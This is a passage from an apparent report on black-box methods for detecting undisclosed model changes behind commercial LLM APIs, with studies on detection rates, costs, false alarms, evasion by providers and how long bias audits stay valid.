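Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models that they had quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words). The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, a very mild form of quantization. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This fits Usama and Qadir's finding that narrow training changes answers on unrelated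 subjects.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one of four Llama models offered by one of nine companies. They used a 1% false-alarm level and required at least half of ten repeated tests to agree. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights that Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's version as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

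This audit was possible because anyone can download Llama and produce reference answers. For a closed model such as GPT-5, the tester needs answers saved before the change. Frequent testing also needs a stricter alarm threshold, since a daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### Tests that need only one word

Cheaper methods use only the start of an answer. Some APIs return the model's probabilities for the likeliest next tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token in reply and record the probabilities. These vary slightly from request to request, partly because of the batching effects that also limit leakage tests. The researchers therefore compare the average over ten requests before a possible change with the average over ten requests after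 it.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models, many of them changed only very slightly. Given a random test of an altered model and one of an unaltered model, the method scores the altered model higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test and 87.8% for a set of 100 algebra questions. The new method could detect even a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA updates were harder to detect because they change the weights much less. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, sending one such request every hour would cost about $0.14 a year.

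The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, even with a high threshold for raising an alarm. Almost all affected open models, which customers might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

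Without confirmation from the companies, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were correct. The method also needs providers to cooperate by returning probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, did so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by looking for prompts on which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. The tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most probable word. But if two words are tied, tiny rounding differences decide between them, and both appear when the tester repeats the prompt. After even a slight change to the model, one word usually becomes clearly more probable and the other stops appearing.

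To find tied prompts, the researchers send random short inputs three times each and keep those whose answers begin with different words. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. To check for a change later, they send each of the five prompts three more times, which takes 15 requests in total.

Three answers are too few to judge a single prompt. If two words each appear half the time, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row with probability 2 × 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 25%. But if the prompts behave independently, the chance that this happens on all five is about 0.1%. The researchers therefore average the results across the prompts.

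The method gave the altered model the higher score about 90% of the time on an enlarged version of the earlier set of altered models. Checking every hour would cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method, a zero-temperature version of Gao and colleagues' test, cost $67 a year to reach 88%.

The researchers found tied prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One of these matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model twice as large. The match is evidence that the method works outside the laboratory, although the company disclosed this particular change.

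### Missed changes and misleading alarms

A change that affects only some requests is harder to find. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model with answers from the original. When 20% came from the quantized model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Such partial changes can happen by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

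A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and use the original model to answer them. For example, a test that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot. A tester can vary the prompts, but then needs reference answers for all of them. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team argue that evasion could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

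Tests for substituted models can also flag honest providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that these providers adjust temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts without documenting it, so a fair test has to allow for many legitimate settings. Cai and colleagues found that, even without random sampling, answers from several API services did not exactly match those from the researchers' own copies of the same models on any of 100 prompts.

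The choice of test can decide the result. *AgentProv* (2026) applied three tests to the same nine commercial endpoints to see whether they served the advertised models. Seven passed a test based on which software tools the model chose to use, and one passed Gao and colleagues' test. Two passed the third test, which *DiFR* (2025) describes as checking how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks the words that the API returned.

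Some of the providers seem to have added hidden system prompts. In a controlled experiment for *AgentProv*, a new system prompt alone made an unchanged model look like a different one. This is a false alarm for a customer who only wants to know whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but a correct alert for an overseer who also needs to know about new system prompts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) makes the related point that an endpoint's behaviour can vary even though the provider considers it the same model throughout.

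### How long an audit stays valid

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which they can rely on for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich tests whether the results of such an audit still describe the model a year later.

Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. Each model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied between profiles, and the name suggested a gender and an origin. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

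The first audit covered one model each from DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI had withdrawn the DeepSeek model from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a dated snapshot, was still available under the same name. Facchini also tested newer models from all four companies and one from Anthropic.

Every model gave more money to founders from elite universities in every round of the audit, but the details varied between rounds. GPT-4.1 gave these founders about €17,000 more on average in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. In 2025 it also favoured founders with French names over those with White American names, but this preference had disappeared a year later.

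A joint test of nine such effects showed a significant change in GPT-4.1 (*p* = 0.005). No single effect was significant after the strictest correction, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than in any one bias. The prompts were identical in both years, and a repeat five weeks after the second audit showed no significant difference from it. But one repeat is not enough to establish how much the model normally varies. The 2025 API responses also don't record which model answered, so the cause remains unknown.

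Reusing an old audit on a newer model can miss bias that has changed form. In DeepSeek's newer model, the bias had mostly moved from how much money founders received to whether they received any. Among founders who received money, the gap between those from elite and other universities fell from €30,435 to €9,403, but the gap in the share of founders who received any rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement.

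Customers may get little warning of such replacements. OpenAI's policy is to give six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, though it allows less for safety or compliance reasons. It gave three months for GPT-4.1 without explaining why. Mistral also gave three months instead of six. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the change in a changelog but not in the model's responses. None of the contracts Facchini reviewed guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

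Facchini proposes that auditors test a company's successive models as a group instead of certifying one, that every API response identify the model version that produced it, and that a model change trigger a new audit. The organisation using the model should also keep its exact prompts and scoring rules so it can repeat the test. These proposals are sensible, and auditing after a change would suit this problem better than auditing on a fixed date. But the version label would still be the provider's own claim, and a trigger based on announcements would miss unannounced updates. Continuous monitoring with a cheap test could catch some of those.

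### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from any of the black-box tests means the distribution of answers has probably changed, but it does not identify which layer is responsible. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that the log-probability method cannot distinguish new weights from new servers. In one of their 37 cases, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

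A tester also cannot judge from the alarm whether the change was substantive. A sensitive test can detect a single step of fine-tuning that no customer would notice. A change to one important behaviour might produce a similar alarm, or none if it affects few requests. The tests cover only the service that the tester can reach, so someone monitoring Anthropic's API would have missed the three changes that harmed its coding product in early 2026. Seven developers on the scorecard run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

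The customer therefore needs a second test for the behaviour it relies on. After an alarm, the hypothetical hospital could run its test messages about dizziness through the vendor's API. Chishti and colleagues want customers to run such checks before they accept an update. If the provider has already replaced the old version, the hospital can at least stop relying on the new one if it fails the check.

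Even then, the hospital would not know whether the vendor had called the update routine, what scope it had declared or which test results it had seen, because that information is in the vendor's internal records. A regulator with the power to demand those records could use the alarm to narrow its request to every change the vendor made in the days before the answers shifted and how the vendor classified each one.
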